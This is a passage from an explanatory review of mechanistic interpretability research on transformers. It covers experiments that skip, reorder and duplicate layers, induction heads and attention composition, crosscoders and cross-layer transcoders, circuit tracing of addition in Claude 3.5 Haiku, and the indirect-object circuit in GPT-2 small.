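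This also shows why repeating one layer can be worse than skipping many. If ten layers each add one unit to the residual stream, all in perpendicular directions, skipping all ten leaves the stream √10, or about 3.2 units, from where it should be. Running one of them ten times instead takes the stream nine units too far in one direction and leaves it one unit short in each of the other nine, an error of √90, or about 9.5 units. Real layers respond to their input and may add less when the change they would make has already been made, but Sun and colleagues did observe a drift of this kind, in which the repeated layer pushed the residual stream outside the range that the later layers had learned to handle.

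Sun and colleagues also gave all the middle layers the same input at once and averaged the outputs. This worked better than skipping the layers but worse than reversing them. Feeding the average back in for more rounds helped, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. A simpler explanation may be that averaging the outputs of M layers keeps only 1/M of what each one adds, so it takes about M rounds to add the usual amount.

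Changing the order of the layers hurt performance on mathematics most. With some of its layers running in parallel, Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Layers that do arithmetic apparently depend on one another's results in a way that layers dealing with common sense mostly do not.

Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, then compared each moved component's output with its output in its usual place and with the output of the neighbour it had displaced. Components mostly produced similar output wherever they were. In the feature-engineering stage, though, a moved MLP's output resembled the displaced neighbour's more than its own usual output, so these MLPs seem to share some work. After the midpoint, moved MLPs kept their usual output, which had almost nothing in common with their neighbours' output. Attention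 heads became more alike towards the top of GPT-2 XL but less alike in Pythia.

The strong form of the unit view fails for these models, but a weaker version holds for neighbouring layers in the first half of the stack. Researchers often describe the same issue as *iterative refinement*, in which each layer slightly improves a shared representation, versus *specialization*, in which layers or parts of layers have distinct jobs. The experiments partly support both. They also don't rule out a mixture within one layer, where most of the output refines the shared representation and one attention head does something that no other component does.

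### How much the later layers add

Simon's condition for studying parts separately was that a change in one part should affect the others only weakly. Csordás and colleagues measured something close to this in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and recording how much each later layer's contribution changed. They kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that even a rarely used dependence would show up.

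When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of the model, it strongly affected the layers above. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above, although it changed the current prediction about as much. In a variant of the experiment, they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a second-half layer this way had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second-half layers each adjust the model's prediction for the current token without computing anything that other layers or later tokens reuse.

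The size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream also drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, since the stream grows as it collects contributions and a change of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of it, but that alone wouldn't produce a sudden drop. The direction of the contributions changes at the same depth. In much of the first half, layers tend to cancel part of what is already in the stream, and from the middle onwards they tend to strengthen it.

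Simon's condition seems to hold fairly well for the second half of the stack, so it may be reasonable to explain those layers separately and add up the results. It doesn't hold for the first half, where most of the computation that later tokens depend on takes place. The main experiments used only ten mathematical word problems, but the main results also held in other Llama and Qwen models.

Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B, layer by layer, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way up each model. They take this to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more and smaller steps. If so, an explanation of a layer in one model might also apply to the layer at the same relative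 depth in another. But a good linear map shows only that similar information is available at similar relative depths, and two models can compute the same information in different ways. These two models also come from one developer and probably learned from much the same text.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped, swapped and repeated layers in six tabular models, which receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. Averaged over 49 small classification datasets, skipping an early layer usually did the most harm and skipping a later one did little, as in language models. Swapping layers did considerably more harm than in language models, so we shouldn't assume that transformers in general tolerate reordering. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models.

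They then trained three small models from scratch: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model, while the model that ran its layer only once did clearly worse. Sun and colleagues had found that a trained middle layer cannot replace its neighbours. The tabular result shows that this failure needn't mean the task requires different layers. Layers with separate weights become different in training, even where one set of weights could have learned the whole task. The result doesn't settle whether language models could also work with one set of weights, because a small tabular model doesn't need to store facts about the world.

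### Running trained layers twice

If layers refine a shared draft, running some of them again might improve it. In *LLM Neuroanatomy* (March 2026), David Noel Ng (dnhkng) described trying this on someone else's fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B. Running a block of seven middle layers twice, without changing any weights, took the model to first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Ng had found the block in 2024 with a search that used different questions, so the leaderboard was a fair test.

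The model card for *RYS XLarge*, the resulting model, lists an average improvement of 2.61%. Scores rose by 17.72% on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, and by 8.16% on hard mathematics, but fell by 2.05% on following instructions. (These seem to be relative changes, since the six individual figures do not average to 2.61.) In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng wrote that duplicating a single layer did nothing, duplicating a block of about seven layers worked, and duplicating larger blocks made the model worse. Ng's explanation is that training produces "discrete functional circuits" that only work whole. On this *functional block* reading, the natural unit of explanation would be a block a few layers long.

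Four other investigations make it possible to check this.

- Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated one attention layer at a time in small Pythia models.
- Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tried to predict the best blocks from activity statistics and then duplicated blocks in several models to test the predictions.
- Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, repeated blocks but averaged the result of each pass with earlier states, to keep the residual stream within its normal range.
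- Ng, in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, searched the 64 layers of the newer Qwen3.5-27B.

| Study | Models | Best place to repeat | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, first post | Qwen2-72B | seven middle layers | six public benchmarks | 2.61% on average |
| Ng, second post | Qwen3.5-27B | layers 26–33 of 64 | 120 mathematics questions, 139 about emotions | +2.8 and +10.1 points |
| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 1 billion weights | one layer in the first 10% | ten tasks, 2,942 questions | 8.8% on average, relative |
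| Panuganti | six models, 0.5 to 7.6 billion weights | three to five layers, often at 10–25% of depth | 250 questions | +0.4 to +10.0 points up to 3 billion weights, −1.6 and −5.6 above 7 billion |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3 8B | blocks at 40–60% of depth | six public benchmarks | −0.6 to +1.4 points |

Studies differ on which layers are best to repeat. Ng found the best blocks near the middle, as did Lys and colleagues, whereas Eyal and colleagues had mixed results there and their best results at the bottom. Panuganti predicted useful blocks both early and at the very top, where Eyal and colleagues mostly saw losses. Model size might explain part of this, but Eyal and colleagues also report a gain of 6.8% from duplicating the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which is no smaller than the models for which Panuganti found losses. The studies also used different scoring methods.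 Eyal and colleagues compared the probabilities of given answers. Panuganti looked for the right answer in generated text, so a change in how a model phrases its answers could look like a change in its reasoning.

Many of the gains are also too small for their tests to distinguish from noise. A score near 50% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, though comparing two models on the same questions reduces the noise somewhat. Panuganti's gain of 0.4 points amounts to a single question. Only one of Lys and colleagues' improvements exceeds the stated error of a single score. They did include a good control, adding random noise of the same size as the change from looping, and this usually did worse than looping. Eyal and colleagues used more questions, but a relative gain of 8.8% on a score of 25% is only about 2 points. They also give inconsistent figures for one of their main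 examples, in which they duplicate the first layer of Pythia 160M once and test it on a task with 86 questions. They report an improvement of 7% in one place and a rise from 0.25 to 0.34 in another.

Searching through many configurations makes this worse, because the best of several hundred will owe its position partly to luck. Ng searched with 16 mathematics questions and 16 about emotions. The best single block gained 21 points in total over these two tests, and the best combination of blocks gained 24. Ng then retested 397 candidates on the larger sets in the table, where the best total gain was about 13 points. That is still substantial, but more than three quarters of it came from the questions about emotions. The mathematics gain amounts to roughly three questions out of 120.

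### A functional block or extra refinement?

If a block performs one complete operation, repeating only part of it should help little, and shifting its boundaries should remove the benefit. On the *extra refinement* reading, the repeated layers improve the draft slightly, so repeating a single layer should also help, and each extra pass should help less than the one before.

Ng's second post fits poorly with the functional block reading. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layer 33 alone gained 9.5 points on the questions about emotions, compared with 10.1 for repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33. If one layer provides 94% of the benefit, there is little reason to think the block works only as a whole, though Ng still sees a core circuit around layers 30–34, with the neighbouring layers adding a little context. The contrast with Qwen2-72B may come from a real difference between the models or from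 the small tests in the earlier search.

The evidence for sharp edges comes mainly from Panuganti and a related project. For Qwen2.5-7B, Panuganti reports that moving the repeated block from layers 3–6 to layers 8–11 lowered reasoning accuracy from 100% to 94.1%, and calls this sharp sensitivity to position. The reasoning scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the test probably had 17 questions and the drop was a single question. A result for Mistral-7B is more convincing. Repeating three layers near the bottom raised the score from 29.4% to 70.6%, apparently seven more correct answers, while extending the block to five layers lost one. Yet the same model lost 5.6 points on the 250-question test, so any improvement from the extra pass was narrow.

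*Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, a post on the forum Hacker News, also describes sharp edges. The jump in the title is from 11 to 38 correct answers out of 50, far too large to be chance. But the starting score is suspiciously low for a model of that size on multiple-choice puzzles. The original model may have reasoned adequately but given its answers in a form the scoring didn't accept.

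Refinement fits the graded effects better. On the same task from Eyal and colleagues, duplicating the first layer once, twice and four times improved the score by 7%, 18% and 22%, and further duplication added little. When they fine-tuned a small component to set how much of a duplicated layer's output to use, it gave the duplicate almost all the weight for early layers and much less for deeper ones. Lad and colleagues found that repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the network improved benchmark scores, and they attributed this to sharper predictions, which would refine the output without additional reasoning.

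Refinement can't fully explain what layers do, because repeating them often hurts performance. Lys and colleagues ran every possible block of Gemma 2 2B for three passes without averaging, and every version did worse than the original on a test of common sense. With averaging, which limits how far the extra passes can move the residual stream, repeating some blocks helped slightly. A trained layer therefore seems to refine the residual stream only while it roughly resembles what the layer received in training.

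Ng proposes that the lowest layers convert text into an internal format and the highest convert it back, so only the layers in between can take their own output as input. This would explain where repetition works, and it is compatible with both readings. To test it, Ng gave Qwen3.5-27B a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Averaged over the layers, the model's representations had a similarity of 0.920 for the same content in different languages, against 0.882 for different content in the same language. The separation was clearest in the middle layers, where the blocks worth repeating also were. Four sentences are a very small sample, but a shared format would also explain why models tolerate having their middle layers skipped or reordered. It doesn't explain why one middle layer is worth repeating and the next is not.

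The evidence modestly favours the view that particular layers refine their input over the view that blocks of layers are indivisible. Benchmark scores can't settle the matter because they don't show what a layer does on its second pass. It might repeat its operation on an improved input, or only increase the model's confidence in its answer. One could distinguish these by comparing the layer's output on each pass, then using activation patching to find which part of the difference changes the answer. So far, repeating layers is another intervention that sometimes works, though no one has explained what the layers do.

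### Results on newer models

Several of these findings have held up on models newer than those in the original experiments. Csordás and colleagues extended the work on skipping layers to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and Ng's second post extended the work on repetition to a model from 2026. In Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist who had read Ng's posts tried 667 configurations of a small language model and reported a 12% gain from one layer, which again counts against the idea that single layers do nothing.

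The evidence from the substitution experiment, the most important one for the unit view, comes from older models. Sun and colleagues ran their variations on models released between 2018 and 2023. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order, despite having about the same size and the same general design.

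## Mechanisms that exist only across layers

Deleting and reordering layers showed that some layers depend on the output of earlier ones, especially in the first half of a model and in arithmetic. It did not show what information passes between them. Elhage and colleagues could study this directly because their transformers were small, with no MLPs and at most two layers, usually with 12 attention heads each. Comparing their one-layer and two-layer models shows what a second copy of the same design adds.

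### What one layer of attention can do

A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone. It can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An attention layer lets the model use earlier tokens too. A head at token B can attend to an earlier token A and raise the score of some next token C. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a *skip-trigram* and write it A … B C, where any number of tokens can come between A and B. In one of their examples, a head at "K" attends to "Israel" earlier in the text and raises the score of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset".

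A head's query and key weights determine how much B attends to A, and its value and output weights determine how attending to A changes the score of C. The effect of a skip-trigram is therefore roughly a product:

effect(A, B, C) = attention(A, B) × output(A, C)

Neither factor depends on all three tokens, so the head makes predictable mistakes. To support both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a head must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The same head then also supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights. In this case, a description of one unit does predict behaviour, including mistakes that would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the network's outputs.

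In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads seem mainly to copy, meaning they raise the score of whatever token they attend to. The researchers say they understand such a model the way one understands a giant linear regression. The algorithm is not mysterious, but the table of a single head's effects covers 50,000 by 50,000 tokens, so it has 2.5 billion entries.

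### Three kinds of composition

An earlier attention head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. This composition makes the heads of a second layer more useful, because without it they would only add more skip-trigrams.

- In *query composition*, the earlier head's output goes into the later head's queries and changes what the later head looks for.
- In *key composition*, it goes into the keys and changes which positions the later head finds.
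- In *value composition*, it goes into the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved.

In value composition, a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. If each head moves information forward by one token, the pair moves it forward by two. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a *virtual attention head* because it has its own attention pattern, the product of the two heads' patterns. Query and key composition are harder to reduce to a single head because the later head can choose where to attend using information that is not in the tokens it compares.

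### An induction head, step by step

Suppose the text so far is A B C A. An induction head should predict B, because B followed A the last time A appeared. In the two-layer model, this takes one head from each layer.

The first-layer head is a *previous-token head*. At each position, it attends mainly to the position before and writes a copy of that position's token into the current position's residual stream. After this layer, the residual stream at position 2 encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. The head writes the copy of A in a different direction from B, so later heads can distinguish them.

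The induction head, in the second layer, then works at position 4. Its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so it compares A with the token *before* each position.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head wrote | Does it match the query, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | the previous token was A | yes |
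| 3 | C | the previous token was B | no |
| 4 | A | the previous token was C | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. The value it reads there comes from the token itself, B, so the head copies B to position 4 and raises B's score as the next token. When there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

In symbols, let x(i) be the starting vector of the token at position i, and let W be a matrix for which x(j)ᵀ W x(i) is large when tokens i and j are the same. The induction head's score for position i, as seen from position 4, is then

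score(i) = x(4)ᵀ W x(i−1)

The "−1" comes from the previous-token head. A similar head in a one-layer model would have to build its keys from x(i), so its score for position 2 would be the same whether the token before B was A or something else. If its query matched A, it would attend to the earlier A itself and copy A again. Later work has proved more general limits on what one layer can compute.

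One-layer models can crudely imitate this mechanism in special cases. Many tokenizers encode "Ralph" as one token when a space comes before it, but split it into "R" and "alph" otherwise. If " Ralph" has already appeared, a single head can attend to it from "R" and predict "alph". Unlike the two-head mechanism, which works for any tokens, that skip-trigram works only for this name.

To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow which could not help with this text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. In all the induction heads, the weight matrices involved in matching and copying also had the properties that the explanation requires.

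Neither head can continue a repeated passage alone. Someone who studied only the previous-token head would correctly report that it copies the preceding token, but would have no reason to connect it with repetition. Studying only the induction head would show that it attends to the right token, but not how it finds it. The wiring view is right about this ability, and unusually exact, because the connection that matters is a single matrix product. Induction heads in larger models also depend on previous-token heads, though not always in this minimal form.

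### Counting the paths

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of heads. If we hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on some text, every head becomes a linear map, and the two-layer model becomes a product of matrices:

output = U (I + H₂₁ + … + H₂₁₂) (I + H₁₁ + … + H₁₁₂) E

E turns tokens into vectors, U turns the final residual stream into scores, I leaves the stream unchanged, and each H is one head, with its layer number first. The formula again leaves out layer normalization. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum whose terms are the complete paths from input to output. At each of the two layers, a path either goes through one of the 12 heads or bypasses the layer, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 paths. One goes directly from input to output, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through two.

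A network with L layers of H attention heads each, and no MLPs, has (1 + H)^L paths. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so even without its MLPs it would have 13^12 paths, or about 23 trillion, through only 144 heads. If every path mattered equally, we could not understand the network by studying heads one at a time.

Elhage and colleagues ran the two-layer model repeatedly with its attention patterns fixed, each time letting information pass through one more head in succession, and measured how much the predictions improved. Most of the improvement came from single heads, particularly those in the second layer. The 144 two-head paths together contributed little.

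The two-head paths represent only value composition, so this result does not contradict the importance of induction heads. The induction head copies B to the output along a single-head path. It depends on the previous-token head to choose where to attend, but the calculation treats attention patterns as fixed. This makes the algebra manageable but leaves out the connection between the two heads that explains induction. The attention score of a second-layer head can be expanded separately, with 13 possible sources on the query side and 13 on the key side, giving 169 terms for each head. In the simplest induction head, one of these terms largely determines where the head attends.

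Elhage and colleagues also measured composition from the weights. They checked how strongly the directions one head writes overlap with those another head reads, compared with random matrices. They first reported that most heads did not compose substantially with others, and that the only strong links ran from one previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads. They later corrected this result because a bug in their code had filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected figure shows more links, mainly because two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head remained just as important.

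The count of paths is thus an upper limit, and a very loose one in this model. It may be less loose in large models, where Elhage and colleagues expected virtual attention heads to matter more. Their measure also shows only which heads can communicate, and it would take an experiment to show that they do so on real text.

### Features that span several layers

MLPs contain about two thirds of the weights of a standard transformer, and the path expansion can't go through them because they are not linear. Their neurons also don't make good units, since many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example with two features in one dimension, where one feature pushes a number up and the other pushes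 it down. If both are rarely active, a readout that ignores negative values for one feature and positive values for the other can recover them almost perfectly, while the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each.

To separate features like these, researchers train a *sparse dictionary*, a large set of artificial features that reconstructs a network's activity with only a few of them active at a time. A related tool, the *transcoder*, reconstructs an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Researchers have usually trained a separate dictionary or transcoder for each layer, which makes it easy to count the same feature many times. A feature that one layer writes stays in the residual stream until something removes it, so later dictionaries have to learn it again.

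*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features are present throughout five layers and combine into a third, which is present in the last three. With a separate dictionary for each layer, there would be 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, although only three are distinct. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives such duplicates as one reason diagrams of a model's computation grow to hundreds of parts.

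A *crosscoder* is a dictionary that covers several layers at once. It computes one shared set of features f from the activity a(l) of all the layers, then reconstructs each layer from the same features:

f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(l) a(l) + b)

â(l) = W_dec(l) f + b(l)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sum runs over the layers. Each feature can have a different output direction in every layer.

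A *cross-layer transcoder* reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If z(k) is the set of features that read from layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) z(k), summed over all k ≤ l

An ordinary transcoder keeps only the term with k = l.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate dictionaries on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder did substantially better, so the layers must share a lot of structure, but it took about twice as much computation to reach a given error. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers on either side. Many stayed fairly strong through most of the model.

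The directions of these features were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but many drifted substantially even while the feature remained strong. So even if a description of the texts that activate a feature holds at both layer 5 and layer 12, the direction found at layer 5 may mean something else at layer 12, and adding it there could have an unexpected effect.

A feature found in several layers can also arise in different ways. In the simplest case, one layer computes it and it passes through the later ones. In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers each compute part of it, more or less in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues note that this is natural in a deep model, because neighbouring layers add to the same stream and the second need not use what the first wrote. Or one layer may compute the feature and the next may read and amplify it. A gradual rise in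 the feature's strength is consistent with both of the last two cases, and Lindsey and colleagues say that separating them would take an analysis of the circuit.

The formula for two neighbouring layers, h + f1(h) + f2(h + f1(h)), suggests a way to test whether the layers build a feature in parallel or the second amplifies the first layer's output. The experimenter leaves f1(h) in the final sum but removes it from the second layer's input, so the second layer computes f2(h). Its share of the feature should stay about the same if the layers were working in parallel and shrink if it was amplifying the first layer's output.

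The strength of a crosscoder feature in each layer is also weaker evidence of a cross-layer mechanism than it seems. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoder features seem to spread evenly across layers when judged by what they reconstruct, but that on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether a feature becomes active. Many features that appear to span the model may therefore depend on activity in only a small part of it.

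### Tracing an addition through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed circuits of this kind in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLPs with transcoder features, added a correction for whatever the features missed, and held the attention patterns fixed. This makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features. They drew each contribution as an arrow in an *attribution graph*, then simplified the graph by keeping only its most influential parts and grouping similar features by hand.

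One of their examples is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku answers 95, and the graph shows several calculations running side by side.

1. At the two numbers, some features represent the last digit, some the exact number and some its approximate size.
2. At the equals sign, features that Ameisen and colleagues call *lookup table* features combine information about both numbers. One group becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it supports answers that end in 5. Other features combine the approximate sizes and indicate a sum somewhere near 92.
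3. Later features combine the last digit with the approximate size. Only 95 fits both, so its score rises.

The lookup step is necessary, and a short argument shows why. Suppose a feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before its threshold, the feature adds one contribution from each number, so its total input p satisfies

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No choice of weights avoids this, so a general sum feature needs some intermediate step between it and the inputs.

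Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of chosen features in the real model. Reversing the features for either number's last digit weakened the lookup features and the later last-digit features, but left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. When they reversed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The same reasoning would predict 92 after reversing "ends in 9", but Haiku answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns in the digits. The experiments are better evidence for the division into two paths than for any exact account of the digits.

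They also looked at the features active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the connections among these features made sense as part of a more general version of the same circuit, so the explanation of one prompt carried over to many others. It explains a sequence of features across layers, though, and a complete description of any one of those layers would list the lookup features among a great many unrelated to addition.

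A second example shows a gap in the method. Asked to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model wrote "DAG". Features for each of the last three words activated features for that word's first letter, which in turn activated features for saying "DAG". Reversing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA". But "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method holds fixed. For the same reason, such a graph would show an induction head copying B but not the previous-token head that determined where it attended.

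### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths through graphs. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from prompt to output of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained on each layer separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer.

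That makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a drawback. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model gets from Copenhagen to Denmark.

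*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that this is a systematic problem and demonstrates it on a small logical network whose steps are known in advance. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. Its first layer detects the differences with neurons such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which equals 1 when a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. Its second layer adds these outputs and subtracts 1, so the result is positive only if both pairs differ.

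A cross-layer transcoder can avoid the second step. The feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) reads only the original inputs and is active for exactly one of the 16 possible combinations. Four features like it cover every case where the answer is yes, and each can write the answer directly into the second layer's output. The trained transcoder found a solution of this type. It reproduced every output correctly without activating any second-layer features, so its graph showed a one-step calculation, although the network takes two steps.

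Common training methods encourage such shortcuts because they add little penalty for writing to extra layers. Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty that depends on the length of the vector made by joining all of a feature's output vectors end to end. A feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers has a vector √9 = 3 times as long as one that writes to a single layer, whereas nine separate single-layer features have nine times the total length. One early feature that writes everywhere therefore incurs a smaller penalty than several that each do one step. Lindsey and colleagues instead added up the lengths for the separate layers when training their crosscoders, which removes this particular advantage.

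It is less clear how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true steps. The paper's evidence is preliminary and consists partly of cases in which the two kinds of transcoder give sharply different explanations. For a memorized passage from a software licence, for example, separate transcoders found general features for lists of verbs that contributed to predicting the next word. In the cross-layer version, early features led directly to the prediction, which suggests almost pure memorization.

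The objection may not hold over a larger range of inputs. A table of four cases is a shortcut that needs few features when only 16 inputs exist, but with more inputs a one-step solution may need far more features than the real steps do. The penalty would then favour the real steps. The addition circuit suggests that this can happen, since the cross-layer transcoder kept the lookup features between the digits and the sum.

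Experiments on the original model provide a partial check on these graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in their graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When they disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for a single tested connection than for a long untested chain. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such graphs, reported in 2025 that several groups had re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. The first public version used separate transcoders, so at least some of the results do not depend on the cross-layer design.

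Separate transcoders are not a reliable standard of comparison either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders on open models and found that many of their features were close copies of single neurons. In later layers, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They reappeared when the transcoder was retrained, and they reflected what the MLP computed. The remaining features varied more between training runs and tracked the MLP's computation poorly. If the two kinds of transcoder disagree about an intermediate step, the step could be an artifact of the transcoder that contains it.

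*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both kinds behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of an image model. Two accounts with different steps can reproduce a network about equally well, so tests on the original network matter more than accuracy for deciding which account is right.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how a cross-layer transcoder distributes its features over the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. They allowed 360 active features per token, an average of ten per layer, and let training determine their placement. Most layers from 10 to 22 received between 12 and 14, while the last layer received only 0.9. Layer 3 received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with how little it takes to let early features write to every later layer.

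The last few layers received little of the feature budget, though not all of them were easy to reconstruct. When every layer got exactly ten features, around 25% of the variation in these last layers' outputs remained unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct what the last layers write. Compared with the equal division, their preferred version reconstructed the last nine layers slightly worse and the other 27 better.

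So features in these transcoders write far into later layers, but the counts don't show why. An early feature may persist to the end of the model, with late layers only adjusting its strength. Or the late layers may compute something new from intermediate results, and the transcoder has learned to predict it at an early layer. One feature correctly describes many layers in the first case, but in the second it leaves out the computation those layers do.

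## Whether an explained type of attention head stays explained

Researchers have found induction heads in models of very different sizes, and they sort many other attention heads into types. Labelling a new head saves work only if what they learned about earlier heads of that type is also true of the new one.

### How a head gets its label

Some tests measure where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. When a token repeats, an induction head should attend to the token that came right after the first occurrence. The *induction score* is the share of attention that goes there, averaged over 1,000 such sequences. They count the 2% of heads with the highest scores in each model as its induction heads, so they will always find some, even in a model with no good examples.

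Other tests measure what a head writes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calculates from a head's weights what it would write if it attended only to a given name. The *copy score* is how often that name is among the five tokens whose scores the head would then raise most. A third kind of test ablates or patches the head and measures the effect on a task.

Heads that pass one of these tests can still behave differently. If the text is A B C A, an induction head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) discusses *anti-induction heads*, which respond to the same repetition by lowering B's score. A test of attention alone wouldn't distinguish the two. The copy score does, but it can't distinguish an induction head from any other head that copies what it attends to.

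We also can't tell how a head works from its label alone. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. This definition doesn't specify whether the head relies on a previous-token head, as it does in the two-layer model.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still refers to this circuit's head types, reports an accuracy of only 79.7% in its own run, so success depends on the prompts and the scoring.)

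Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. They found 26 heads of seven types.

| Type | Heads | Work in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
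| Induction | 4 | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly copy names if the name movers are gone |

The circuit kept 87% of the original difference between the two names' scores when every other attention head was replaced by its average output. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. As predicted, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model score the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". But Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so their account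 is incomplete.

The induction heads are the most interesting part of the circuit for judging labels. Two of the four clearly pass the usual test on random tokens, and path patching confirmed that they depend on previous-token heads. At the second "John", such a head attends to "went" and should raise the score of "went" as the next word, which would not help the model choose between Mary and John. The later heads instead use information about where the first "John" was.

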